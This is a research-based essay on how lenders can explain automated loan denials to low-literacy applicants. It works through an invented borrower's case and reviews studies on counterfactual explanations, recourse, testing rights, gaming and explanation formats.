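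Some participants blamed themselves when a loan app turned them down without giving a reason. One woman, who was sure she deserved a loan because of her tax record, told the interviewers, "Maybe I made some mistake while typing." Another participant decided such apps were not meant for people like him and gave up on them. Participants were often too ashamed of bad experiences to tell friends who might have helped.

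This is a small group, and not specifically one with low literacy. The lead researcher, who did most of the interviews, also warned that her evident caste and class privilege may have affected what people told her. But the pattern fits Amina's situation closely enough to be relevant. She can say whether a date is right without quarrelling with someone she may need next month, which she would have to do if she used a right to dispute the decision. This inference needs testing with people like her.

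The interviews also suggest what denied applicants want to know. Karimi and colleagues say applicants have two questions, why they were denied and what to do next. The woman who worried about her typing also wanted to know whether the denial was her fault. Others lacked more basic information. One participant learned what a credit score was only after his own had fallen so low that nobody would lend to him. An explanation that begins with weights and factors skips these questions, although a sentence or two could answer them.

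### A right to test the system

If people are poor at judging a system from a description, another option is to let them try it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a right to do this for people harmed by a decision that an automated system contributed to. They would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the version that made the decision. They could resubmit their application up to 50 times and see the score each time, but they could not see inside the model. They would choose which facts to change, whereas the company makes that choice in an ordinary counterfactual explanation.

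An applicant would have grounds for appeal if a change that ought to be irrelevant, such as another spelling of her name, turned a denial into an approval or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points. The company would then have to justify the difference, though the decision would not automatically change. If the company had not kept the original version, the presumption would favour the applicant. Before spending time on a dispute, Amina could also use the test to see whether removing the late mark would get her the loan.

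Stewart supports the proposed testing right with 168 legal cases about automated decisions. In the concluded cases, people who obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people who obtained none won 1 of 11. Once people had evidence, the quality of the company's explanation made almost no difference. These figures show very little about what the right would achieve because, as Stewart acknowledges, people with strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. One researcher coded all the cases, and some counts differ between tables. The better argument for the right is that nobody can fairly challenge a decision they have no way to check.

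Companies' most obvious objection is that applicants will learn to game the system. Stewart answers that 50 tests cover less than 1% of the possibilities in a complex model, and that testers have sent matched pairs of applicants to US landlords since 1968 without the predicted abuse. This is less convincing for a simple scorecard like the one Amina's lender uses. If the card adds up points from four factors with five bands each, someone could change one band at a time and work out the whole card in 17 tests. How much this matters depends on which facts people can fake. Amina can't invent years as a customer, but she could pass a cousin's money through her account to make her deposits look larger.

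Companies could also cheat by making the test copy behave better than the real system. Stewart would counter this with unannounced audits and penalties. People could also disagree about which changes should be irrelevant. For example, a lender might insist that hourly and annual pay indicate different risks.

For people with low literacy, the difficulty is having to think of something to test. Stewart proposes running a standard set of 10 to 15 tests automatically and sending the person a plain-language report, written at an eighth-grade level or below. Publicly funded services would help with harder cases. Eighth-grade text, the level of a 13- or 14-year-old, is easier than Colorado's sample notices but probably still too hard for many adults at or below Level 1. Stewart accepts that most people may need professional help, and did not try the system out on applicants. The tests may be most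 useful to a caseworker or legal-aid lawyer acting for someone like Amina.

### When nothing will help

Sometimes the record is right, the decision is sound and the applicant can do nothing to change it. Arunkumar's counts suggest that this is common under fixed rules. The explanation should make this clear, because otherwise people may waste money trying to qualify or assume that they filled in the form badly. It should also distinguish "never" from "not yet". If Amina's lender ignores late payments after a year, "apply again next October" is advice she can follow just by waiting.

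Suggesting another lender requires care, because a loan app that nobody has checked could do Amina more harm than the denial did. One participant in Ramesh and colleagues' study had loans from four apps at once and was borrowing from one lender to repay another. Some lenders harassed borrowers over as little as 2,000 rupees ($27). In one case, a lender sent a man's photo and loan details to his friends and relatives, and he lost his job and attempted suicide. If Amina's own lender would approve $50, it should offer her that. Otherwise the explanation should name one lender or public programme that someone has checked, and give its phone number.

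## Working out which changes would reverse the decision

Telling someone to change her circumstances and reapply makes sense only if the change would work, and checking that takes the lender's rule. The scorecard that Amina's lender has used so far shows her points but not how the lender arrived at them. From here on her lender uses a simpler rule, also invented, and approves anyone with at least 60 points:

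points = 30 + 3m + 20c − d

Here m is the number of months with regular deposits in the last 12, c is 1 if the applicant has had no late repayment in the last six months and 0 otherwise, and d is what she owes other lenders, in hundreds of dollars. Amina has six months of deposits, a late repayment two months ago and $500 of debt. That gives her 30 + 18 + 0 − 5 = 43 points, 17 short of approval.

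A perfect record would earn 86 points. Amina loses 20 for the late repayment, 18 for the months without deposits and 5 for the debt, so a list of reasons would have them in that order. She could learn little from that order about which changes would reverse the denial.

| What happens | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 43 | Denied |
| She pays off the whole $500 | 48 | Denied |
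| The lender removes a late mark that was wrong | 63 | Approved |
| She waits four months, until the mark lapses, and makes no more deposits | 63 | Approved |
| She waits four months and keeps up her deposits | 75 | Approved |

With three facts, anyone can do this by hand. Real models may use dozens, so researchers treat the question as a search problem.

### The nearest profile that would pass

The search in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* keeps the lender's model fixed and varies the applicant. It looks for an imagined profile x′ that gets the desired score and differs as little as possible from the real profile x:

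find the x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), raising λ step by step

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the imagined profile, and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first part of the formula is a penalty for missing that score, and the second is the distance between the two profiles. The program starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′. It runs from several random starting points because a single run can get stuck, and the different results can serve as alternative explanations.

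The suggested distance adds up the change in each fact k after dividing it by a number that shows how much that fact usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. For debts, it is the median of the gaps between each applicant's debt and the median debt. A $100 change therefore counts for little if applicants' debts vary widely. Distances of this kind also tend to limit the changes to a few facts, which keeps the explanation short.

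Suppose the MAD is three months for deposits and $200 for debts. A profile with 12 months of deposits would score 61, at a distance of 6/3 = 2 from Amina's. One with 11 months and $200 less debt would score 60, at a distance of about 2.7, so the search picks the first. The late mark is a yes-or-no fact. If most applicants have no mark, its MAD is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so a programmer has to choose a scale by hand. If removing the mark counts as a distance of 1, Amina will hear that she would have got the loan if she had not repaid late. If it counts as 3, she will hear that she would have got it with regular deposits in all of the last 12 months. Both statements are true, but she can't act on either because they describe changes to her past.

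The search can propose changes that people cannot make. In one test, a model predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The search proposed a change of race for black students but not for white ones. This is useless as advice, but it can help someone contest a decision because it shows that the model's predictions for those students depended on race. Race may have affected a decision even if the explanation doesn't mention it.

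### The cheapest change a person can make

Ustun and colleagues restrict the search to changes that the person could make:

minimise cost(a; x) such that f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is a set of changes, A(x) contains all the changes open to someone with profile x, and +1 means approval. From the changes open to this person that would win approval, the program picks the one that is easiest for the person to make. Under a points rule, the points gained must at least equal the shortfall, so Amina needs 3 × (extra deposit months) + 20 (if the late mark goes) + (hundreds of dollars repaid) to come to at least 17. Where several fixed rules can each deny an application, the change must satisfy all of them.

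Much depends on what the lender, or whoever programs its system, includes in A(x). Age cannot be on the list. Some facts can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a PhD but not lose one. Others have limits, such as the number of credit cards a person holds, which must be a whole number. People can also change some facts, such as being married, that a lender should not ask them to change.

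In Amina's case, A(x) contains only debt repayments if it covers just what she can do today, because her deposits and her late repayment are in the past. Extending it to the next few months adds her best option.

The lender also decides which changes count as easy. Ustun and colleagues measure difficulty by how far a person would move relative to other applicants. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves the share of applicants above the person, while moving from the 50th to the 55th reduces it only from 50% to 45%. Under their formula, the first move is more than six times as hard. By default, the same percentile move is equally hard for every fact, although an expert can adjust this.

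A person should still look over the results. One list the program produced for a 28-year-old included raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from none to one. The model had presumably learned an odd weight, and the program used it as it was.

### Proving that nothing would work

If no change in A(x) leads to approval, a lender should be able to say so with confidence. Under a points rule where each fact can change separately, the lender can prove it by adding up the most the person could gain on each fact and comparing the total with her shortfall. Amina could gain at most 5 points today and needs 17, so nothing she does today will get her the $200.

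Larger models need a computer. Ustun and colleagues use integer programming, a standard technique for choosing among whole-number options. In their experiments, it either found the easiest change or proved that none existed in under a tenth of a second. When the nearest-profile search finds no change, one may still exist.

The proof depends on the limits someone set on the possible changes. If they are too tight, the lender will tell people that no change would reverse the denial when one would. Ustun and colleagues recommend setting loose limits and checking how hard each change would be, which exposes unrealistic solutions such as a twentyfold rise in income.

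Running the same program on many applicants shows a lender how its own choices leave some people unable to reverse a denial. Ustun and colleagues ran it on data from 30,000 credit card customers. They trained several versions of a model, varying a setting that controls how many facts it uses. The setting barely affected accuracy, but in the versions that used fewer facts, some people had no recourse. Among those who had some, the median person had to move at least 39 percentiles on some fact, compared with 20 in the versions that used more facts. Some people had no recourse because the model considered whether they had ever defaulted. Considering only recent defaults would give them recourse.

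Amina would also be affected if her lender counted any late repayment, however old. If she could not pay down her debt, she would then need deposits in all 12 months, which would give her 61 points after six months rather than 75 after four. If the pass mark were also 70, she could not get a loan, because her score could never exceed 30 + 36 = 66.

### When a true reason is useless advice

Every reason on Amina's list is accurate, but the debt is the only one she can act on this week, and paying it off would not be enough to reverse the decision.

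Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose a test that would catch this. For each fact j, they take all the changes that the person could make to it and calculate the share that would win approval:

μ_j(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ A_j(x) )

A score of 0 means no change to that fact alone would reverse the decision, and a score of 1 means any change would. Amina can reduce her debt to $400, $300, $200, $100 or nothing. None of these gets her to 60, so debt scores 0 out of 5.

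She can raise her months of deposits to any number from 7 to 12. If everything else stayed the same, only 12 would be enough, so deposits would score 1/6. But Cheon and colleagues also count the knock-on effects of a change, and by the time she has 10 months of deposits, the late mark will have lapsed. She would then pass with 10, 11 or 12 months, so deposits score 1/2. Although the late repayment is first on her list of reasons, it scores 0 if it really happened, because she cannot undo it.

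Cheon and colleagues measured how common this problem is by producing lists of up to four reasons with SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for estimating how much each fact contributed to a decision. One of their datasets came from the credit-scoring company FICO and covered 5,842 people. With a simple points-style model, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no fact that would reverse the denial if changed alone. Leaving out facts that nobody can change lowered these figures only to 70.3% and 76.8%. On a dataset of about 120,000 borrowers, SHAP did better, but 46.8% of its lists still contained no such fact.

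For many people, no single change would reverse a denial. Among those whom the model denied in the FICO data, 41.0% could reverse the decision by changing one fact, 36.8% had to change two or more, and 22.2% could not reverse it at all. The last figure ranged from 0.2% to 53.1% across the datasets and models that the researchers tested. Real applicants would probably fare worse, because the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, not those that a particular person can't afford.

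Even a fact with a good score may mislead people who don't know how far to change it, or in which direction. With a more complex model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of her available credit. The model would approve her if she cut this to 66%, but not if she cut it to 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, would get the loan only by earning at least 581 less.

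A lender that replaced its reason list with responsive facts would also leave some applicants without an explanation, because Cheon and colleagues give a list only to people who could succeed with one change. They suggest that a lender could withhold the explanation from people who have no way to get approved and alert developers or regulators instead. US credit law would not allow that, because everyone a lender denies has a right to the reasons.

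In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) object more generally to putting useful advice ahead of the main reason. They imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of age. The bank could truthfully say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. The applicant would then work on their finances without learning that age counted most against them and that they might have grounds to challenge the decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to a landlord whose building broke the fire rules and who, after a fire, tells the tenants that it would have spread less if they had kept no books or furniture along the walls.

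This is a good objection to giving advice instead of the reason, but a lender can give both. Amina's lender can tell her that the late repayment was the main reason, even though she can't change it, and that it will stop counting in four months.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Recourse calculations rest on assumptions that are easy to miss. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) starts with one of them, that a change to a fact in a model corresponds to an action in someone's life. Suppose a lender scores income and time in the current job, and tells an applicant how much more he needs to earn. If he moves to a better-paid job, his time in the job falls to zero and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise, both facts improve and a smaller raise than the lender named may be enough.

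Amina has a similar problem. If she uses $100 to pay down her debt and so misses a month's regular deposit, she gains one point but misses out on three. A program that treats debt and deposits as independent would not account for this.

Taking such links into account requires a model of how the facts affect one another, and Karimi and colleagues point out that nobody can build one from observed data alone. They reviewed more than 50 methods and found that the vast majority compute a profile that would have passed, but not the actions that would lead to it. A lender with four facts in its rule might only need to ask a few experienced loan officers which facts tend to change together.

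Another assumption, which Barocas and colleagues dispute, is that data on other applicants show how hard a change is. Someone might be able to qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. Waiting is better if the raise would take six months of gruelling work, but not if he needs the money now and could switch to a better-paid job tomorrow. Percentiles don't reflect these circumstances. Clearing $500 might move Amina only a few places among the lender's applicants and still be far more than she can pay. The usual methods also consider one decision at a time, so they don't account for what else she needed the money for.

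Finally, the calculation assumes that the lender's model will be the same when the person reapplies. The lender can deal with this itself by promising to honour the stated terms until a certain date. Amina's lender might promise to score her under today's rule if she reapplies within six months, which would give her two months to apply after the late mark lapses. If defaults rise in the meantime, the lender will have to accept some people it would by then prefer to refuse. It could limit this risk by keeping the period short and the guaranteed loan small.

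A lender that won't make such a promise can at least recommend a change with some margin. If it raised its pass mark from 60 to 65, Amina would fail with the 63 points she gets by only waiting, but pass with the 75 she gets by also keeping up her deposits. A margin would also protect her against changes that the advice doesn't mention. With 75 points, her debts could rise to $2,000 before she fell below 60. Ustun and colleagues suggest building in such a buffer, or listing the facts that must not get worse. The only item that matters on Amina's list would be another late repayment, which would bring her down to 55.

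### Asking what this person can change

All these methods decide in advance what applicants in general can do. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, put the individual's own limits into the calculation. Hard limits are the facts that this person cannot change at all, even if most people can. Soft limits concern how difficult she finds the remaining changes. The program searches only among the changes that she has left open, and weights their costs by her answers:

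cost_u(A; x) = Σ w_u,i × cost(x_i)

where w_u,i is how hard person u finds it to act on fact i. Budde and colleagues collect the answers before computing anything. In the simplest version, people sort facts into those they can and cannot change. They can also rank the ones they can change by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score.

In experiments on synthetic and real datasets, hard limits made the recommendations substantially worse by the usual measures. Fewer reversed the decision, and more led to combinations of facts that are rare among real people. Soft limits worsened the recommendations less, but the program still recommended the changes that people liked least. Some of the loss seems to be an improvement in honesty, since advice that a person could never have followed doesn't help her. Setting limits for each person also revealed differences between social groups in how hard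 it is to reverse a decision, which a single list of changeable facts had hidden.

The sorting version looks feasible for people who read little, because someone could ask the questions aloud. That is an inference, since the experiments tested the calculation on datasets but did not try the questions on applicants. The lender would only need to ask Amina whether she can pay off any of the $500 in the next few months and whether she can keep up her deposits. If she says no to both, she still reaches 63 by waiting, and the lender can tell her so without suggesting anything she has just ruled out.

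Budde and colleagues assume that people will answer truthfully because a false answer only gets them worse advice. But Amina may fear that admitting to a lender that she can't repay a debt would hurt her chances, so the lender should first tell her that her answers won't affect any decision, and keep that promise.

### Whether disclosure invites gaming

Companies fear that applicants will game the system if they are told what to change, or if they are given Stewart's testing right. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested how much harm such gaming does. They built an app for smartphone owners in Kenya that imitated the phone-lending apps common there. It recorded how people used their phones, such as how many calls they made, to infer things like their income.

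*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes the set-up. The researchers recruited 1,557 participants around Nairobi. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so they offered weekly rewards instead, for example up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that the person was a high earner. They told some participants only the goal and showed others the whole rule, with sliders for trying out different behaviour.

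People who knew only the goal responded erratically. The rule for high earners rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts, but they tended to do the opposite. People who saw the rule moved closer to what it rewarded, though their behaviour was also noisy. When the researchers disclosed standard rules, the predictions became 23% less accurate.

Björkegren and colleagues then tried rules that anticipate gaming. They had already paid randomly chosen participants to change one behaviour at a time, which showed how easily people could fake each one. Texts were easier to fake than calls, and outgoing messages were easier than incoming ones. In their model, a person whose natural behaviour is x shifts to x + C⁻¹β, where β is the weight the rule puts on each behaviour and C measures how hard each is to fake. The method chooses the weights that predict best after people have shifted, which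 generally means relying less on behaviours that are easy to fake. With these rules, disclosure reduced accuracy by 9.3%, with a margin of error from about 1% to 18%.

The objection is therefore partly right, but a lender can cut the damage from gaming by more than half without keeping its rule secret. The experiment also probably makes gaming look worse than it would be in a case like Amina's. Sending fewer texts does not make anyone richer, whereas repaying on time does make someone a better borrower. The researchers also disclosed an entire rule, and Amina needs to know only the parts that apply to her.

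Disclosing the rule may also be fairer. In the 2020 version, participants in the top tenth for gaming ability found gaming the rule at least 2.5 times as easy as those in the bottom tenth, and people with good technical skills had an advantage. If a secret rule leaks, those people are likely to benefit first, while someone who reads little may never hear of it. The study did not compare participants by literacy, and its sample of smartphone owners, 83% of whom chose to get their messages in English, probably included few people who struggle to read. Even so, focus groups had trouble with decimals, according to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, so the researchers wrote "3 shillings per 10 texts" instead of 0.3 shillings per text.

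In Amina's rule, deposits are the easiest fact to fake. To protect itself, her lender could give 2 points for each month of deposits instead of 3. She would still reach 65 when the late mark lapses, so the lender could give her the same advice.

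## Choosing between a list of reasons, a target and a range

Once Amina's lender knows what would reverse her denial, it still has to choose whether to give her a list of reasons, a target (one profile that would have passed) or a range. Recourse researchers have mostly worked on computing targets and assumed that these help people most. A few have compared what people manage to do with each kind of explanation.

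### Reasons against targets

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos asked online volunteers to play career counsellors. Each volunteer saw the CV of an invented student whom an employer had rejected for a paid internship. The CV rated four skills from zero to five stars, and a note from the hiring manager explained the rejection. The volunteer chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and each course added a star to one skill. The student was short of money and at risk of eviction, so the plan had to work quickly. Volunteers earned a bonus of 5 cents if their plan worked within two semesters, 1 cent if it took three, and nothing if it failed.

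The hiring manager's note either ranked the three skills that mattered most (the reason list) or showed the successful CV closest to the student's own (the target). Both were based on a simple weighted sum that the volunteers never saw. The researchers picked CVs for which only seven combinations of courses would work, so that random choices would seldom succeed.

Neither the scoring model nor the note accounted for the timetable. In half the tasks, the student could finish the target's courses within two semesters. In the other half, those courses took three semesters, although a different combination could have been finished in two. The awkward timetable represents anything in an applicant's life that the lender's data leaves out, such as childcare that rules out extra shifts.

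Among the 100 volunteers in the analysis, plans based on a target succeeded 78.5% of the time and plans based on a list of reasons 77.2%, which is not a reliable difference. With the awkward timetable, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with a target and 2.47 with a list. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so about 90% of the successful target plans took three, compared with about half of the successful list plans. When the timetable suited the target, the target was slightly faster, at 2.00 semesters against 2.08. Despite the slower plans with the awkward timetable, 74% of the volunteers preferred the target.

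Their written comments help to explain this. Most people who saw a target copied it. Many who saw a list noticed that the top skill was not offered in the first semester and got the stars they needed from other skills. People who preferred targets liked having exact numbers, which made the choice easier. Those who preferred lists felt freer to fit the courses to the student's situation.

Upadhyay and colleagues tried to improve on the list in two more experiments, with data from 100 and 102 volunteers. One replaced the list with a bar chart of how much each skill counted. The other showed two targets side by side. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the form named in that row and the second is for the reason list.

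| Form compared with a reason list | Plans that succeeded | Semesters, timetable suits the advice | Semesters, timetable clashes | Preferred this form to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Bars showing weights | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two targets | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

The bars did not raise success, and they slowed people down a little when the timetable clashed. Some volunteers saw that one skill counted for about twice as much as the others and insisted on it.

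Two targets raised success by almost 16 percentage points. When only one target suited the timetable, people usually picked that one, and their successful plans took 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 with a list. But when both clashed with the timetable, people followed one of them anyway, and about 95% of their successful plans were slow. Some felt they had no choice, though a faster plan existed.

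Whether a list or two targets is better depends on how much harm a failed application does compared with a delay. Upadhyay and colleagues put most weight on speed when a person's circumstances clash with the advice, because they think this is closest to real life, and the list did better on that measure in all three experiments. But in the last experiment, more than a quarter of the plans based on a list failed, compared with about one in eight of those based on two targets. Someone who would give up after a second refusal might be better off with a slow plan that works.

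The list in these experiments was also much better than the ones lenders usually send. It ranked the skills, the student could improve all of them, and another star always helped. A lawful credit notice doesn't have to show which way a factor counted or include anything the applicant can change. Before they began, the volunteers also practised on two tasks and saw whether their plans had worked. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a target can narrow people's thinking, but they offer little support for the idea that an ordinary denial notice is good enough.

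None of the volunteers was the applicant the employer had refused. A real applicant knows her own circumstances better than a counsellor does, so she might get more out of a list. But she would also have to work out how a gain on one fact makes up for a weakness on another. Upadhyay and colleagues suspect that people dislike lists because acting on one takes more mental steps. Those extra steps may be too many for someone who already struggles with the words, though this is an inference, because the researchers did not measure how well the volunteers read.

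### Single values against ranges

Another weakness of a target is that people rarely end up with exactly the profile it describes. Amina's debts will probably be different in four months, and a target doesn't show her how much they can change. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues tested whether ranges solve this problem.

Researchers trained a model to approve or reject loans using four facts: the applicant's income, any co-applicant's income, the size of the loan and the time allowed to repay it. They then explained rejections to 252 online volunteers, who imagined being the applicants. Some saw a target, such as an income of $854 a month, and others saw a range, such as $412 to $1,013. The model was certain to approve an application if every value was inside its range.

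Each volunteer answered 12 questions. Four asked which of two changes, if either, was more likely to win approval. Four asked volunteers to predict the decision on a new application. The last four described an application that the model had approved and asked which fact could lead to rejection if it changed slightly. People with ranges got 9.24 answers right on average. People with targets got 5.46, only a little better than the 4.3 or so expected from random guessing (4 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4, if either "likely to be accepted" answer counts as correct for an approved application).

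Of the 125 people given a target, 45 said they looked for values close to it. This can fail because an application near the target may fall just outside what the model accepts, while one further away passes. Of the 127 people given ranges, 59 said they checked whether each value fell inside the limits, which is more reliable. People with ranges were also more confident, and more confident people tended to score higher.

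The study's design accounts for part of the gap. In the last four questions, the researchers moved one value close to the edge of its range, and a target does not show where that edge is. But people with ranges did better on all three kinds of question, and knowing the edges is also useful to someone who has to keep her finances steady while she waits.

VanNostrand and colleagues also gave some people the numbers in a table, some in sentences and some on number lines. The format made no detectable difference to how much people understood, but all three versions shared the same colours and layout, so bolder design changes might matter. People answered the questions faster with number lines (6.0 minutes on average) than with sentences (8.2 minutes).

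All the volunteers were native English speakers, and only 27 had no education beyond high school. Slow readers would probably lose even more time on the sentences, but the experiment doesn't show whether some would find a number line harder than a sentence that someone reads aloud to them.

Even with clear explanations, 69 of the 252 people were puzzled about the reasons for the model's requirements. It sometimes recommended a lower income or a bigger loan, and a few people began to suspect that the lender was trying to trap borrowers in debt. A range can show people what the model accepts without giving them a reason to believe the rule is sensible.

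Amina's lender avoids this problem because, under its rule, more deposits and less debt always help. The lender also needs to give only one end of each range. "No more than $800" means the same as "between $0 and $800", and one limit is probably easier to remember than two, especially for someone with weak number skills. A lender whose model rejects incomes that are too high as well as too low would have to give both ends.

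Some facts, such as "no late repayments", fall into categories and need no number. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people learned about a system that judged whether someone was too drunk to drive. People understood the system better when the explanations used categories than when they used quantities.

### Small changes and named steps

Methods for computing recourse favour small changes on the assumption that people are more likely to accept and act on them. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this assumption on 362 Japanese employees who were interested in a car loan. The participants imagined applying for one and gave 16 facts about themselves, including their job title and their best score on an English test. Two weeks later, they learned that the lender had rejected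 them and received five suggested changes to their profile. They rated each change on a seven-point scale, first as an explanation of the rejection and then as something they would do.

Tominaga and colleagues measured the size of a change by how many facts it altered and by how much in total. People became less willing to act as the changes grew, until their willingness levelled off. But the size of the change had no detectable effect on whether they thought the explanation was reasonable.

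Some people did not believe that a tiny change could matter. One participant received a suggestion to work from home for two to four hours a day instead of less than two, and dismissed it as "Almost same". Large changes led some people to blame themselves. One person whose suggested profile included a doctorate and two side jobs found the explanation fairly reasonable "Because I realize how much I'm not enough".

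The participants who doubted the explanations were right. The researchers had rejected everyone because the loan was a third of each person's annual income and the hidden limit was a quarter. Income was not among the 16 facts, so none of the suggestions mentioned the true reason. This may be partly why size made no difference to how reasonable the explanations seemed. People accepted reasons that had played no part in the decision, so lenders who judge an explanation by whether applicants accept it may be misled.

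People can still be unsure how to make a small change. If Amina hears only that she needs 10 months of deposits, she has to work out that this means paying something into her account each month. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) proposed explanations that tell people what step to take. They asked 54 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to act as loan officers and rank three explanations in each of 15 cases. One gave only the target, another added general advice such as reducing debt, and the third named a specific step such as paying off a car loan.

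The workers put the specific step first in 49% of their rankings, general advice in 26% and the target alone in 25%. But in one case, where the applicant earned $30,000 and needed more than $42,000, the explanations with advice suggested things like a better job or a second one, and many workers found them condescending or rude. No single form suited everyone. The workers were choosing for imaginary customers, and nobody tested whether naming a step leads applicants to take it.

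The applicant could also shape the advice herself. GAM Coach, an interactive tool that Upadhyay and colleagues discuss, lets people mark how hard each change would be and set limits on it, then draws up new plans. Its users found it useful and preferred the personalised plans to the default ones. In the internship experiments, though, people also preferred the forms that slowed them down, so their approval is weak evidence that the plans would work. Upadhyay and colleagues recommend testing such tools on tasks like theirs, in which the system doesn't know some of the person's circumstances. The tool currently requires a screen and some confidence in using one, so someone would have to read its questions aloud to Amina.

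### People who know little about AI

The volunteers in most of these experiments were used to online tasks. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, studied 410 human resources managers in Germany, who needed explanations for their work. The managers looked at a dashboard that automatically ranked job applicants, then saw it again with one of three additions: a list of important features, "what if?" statements about changes that would alter the result, or a description of the ranking criteria. Each time, they judged whether five factual statements about the dashboard were right, wrong or impossible to tell from what it showed.

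Kalff and Simbeck divided the managers into three groups by how much they said they knew about AI. In the lowest group, the "what if?" statements reduced the average number of correct answers from 2.93 to 2.36 out of five. The other two groups showed no significant change. The ranking criteria lowered all three groups' scores. The list of important features helped only the managers who rated their AI knowledge highest. Their average rose from 1.98 to 3.35, but it had started unusually low, so part of the gain may be chance.

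Each addition raised the managers' average rating of the dashboard, even when it did not help them understand it. Managers who claimed to know a lot about AI were no better at reading the original dashboard than those who claimed to know little, and in some comparisons they were worse. Their ratings may partly reflect overconfidence.

The evidence that "what if?" statements do harm is tentative. Only about 30 managers in the lowest group saw that version, and the difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.031). Kalff and Simbeck tested nine combinations of group and explanation, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for nine tests. The managers were also judging a ranking of other people and had no decision about themselves to reverse. The drop caused by the ranking criteria is more convincing because it appeared in every group. It also fits the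 Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, in which people who saw the exact decision rule were the worst at spotting bad decisions.

Upadhyay and colleagues used a short questionnaire to compare people who enjoy mental effort with people who don't. The two groups showed the same pattern in nearly every comparison. The exception was that, when the timetable clashed, volunteers who enjoy mental effort planned faster with the list than with the bar chart, while the others were about equally slow with both.

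These results concern knowledge of AI and thinking style, not reading, so they are not evidence about low literacy. At most, they give a reason for caution. Extra information can lower understanding even among professionals who read well, so it seems unlikely to be harmless for people who read slowly.

### A rule for choosing, applied to Amina

The results suggest a rule for a lender that can compute what would reverse its decision:

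- Give the main reason in every case, because the applicant may need it to contest the decision.
- If only one feasible change would work, name it as a step and say when to reapply.
- If two would work and they ask for different things, such as time and money, give both and let the applicant choose.
- Replace exact values with limits wherever a fact may move before she reapplies.
- If the lender cannot tell which changes are feasible, ask her, and if it can't ask, give a short ranked list of things that she could change and that would help.

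Amina was denied mainly because of a late repayment. Suppose it was on 9 October, so that it stops counting after 9 April. In the internship experiments, the target did harm by hiding a faster way to succeed. Amina has no faster way, because nothing she does will get her the $200 while the late repayment still counts. She therefore loses nothing if the only advice she hears is to reapply after 9 April. If she can't wait that long, she needs to know the date straight away, so that she can ask for $50 or try elsewhere.

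A target taken from her file would add that she should owe $500 and have six months of deposits, and she might then worry that borrowing another $100 would ruin her chances. A limit would tell her how much she can owe and still pass. With the late mark gone and no further deposits, she would have 30 + 18 + 20 = 68 points before her debts count, so she passes if she owes other lenders no more than $800. The limit is higher if she keeps up her deposits, but $800 works whether or not she does, and giving only that figure leaves her less to remember. Her explanation then covers the late repayment, the date, the $800 limit and a warning not to repay late again.

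The rule's weakest point is that it combines results from separate experiments. Upadhyay and colleagues compared targets with lists, and VanNostrand and colleagues compared targets with ranges, but neither group compared ranges with lists. VanNostrand and colleagues also measured understanding without asking anyone to plan how to get approved, so a range might narrow people's thinking as much as a target does. Nearly all the evidence comes from volunteers who read well, and the four-part explanation is untested.

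Its length is also a risk. If Amina can remember only one thing, it should be the date, because her debts are well below the limit and she can get the loan by waiting. A lender could give her the date and the reason first and save the debt limit for when she asks, or for a reminder in April. But if her debts were already at $750, the limit would matter as much as the date, and leaving it out could lead to another denial.

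## Having a language model write the explanation

Amina's lender could produce her explanation without AI by putting a date and an amount into a fixed sentence, because it has one short rule and needs only a few messages. A benefits agency may have dozens of rules and thousands of letters in official language. Agencies and companies in that position are turning to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text in response to an instruction.

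### Why institutions use them

A lender that uses SHAP may learn that one fact about an applicant has a value of +0.135, which means nothing to the applicant. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes the usual remedy. The lender gives a language model the applicant's file and the few facts that counted most, with their SHAP values, and the model writes a short letter. Earlier research found that people without technical training prefer such letters to the numbers.

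Others want to rewrite texts they already have. According to the OECD's *Text Simplification for Citizens with GenAI*, specialists at Italy's social security institute had slowly simplified more than 700 texts by hand before the institute tried a language model. In a test with 1,620 people, more than 70% of responses favoured the model's version over the original. The test measured which version people liked and found clear, but not whether the model's version helped anyone claim a benefit.

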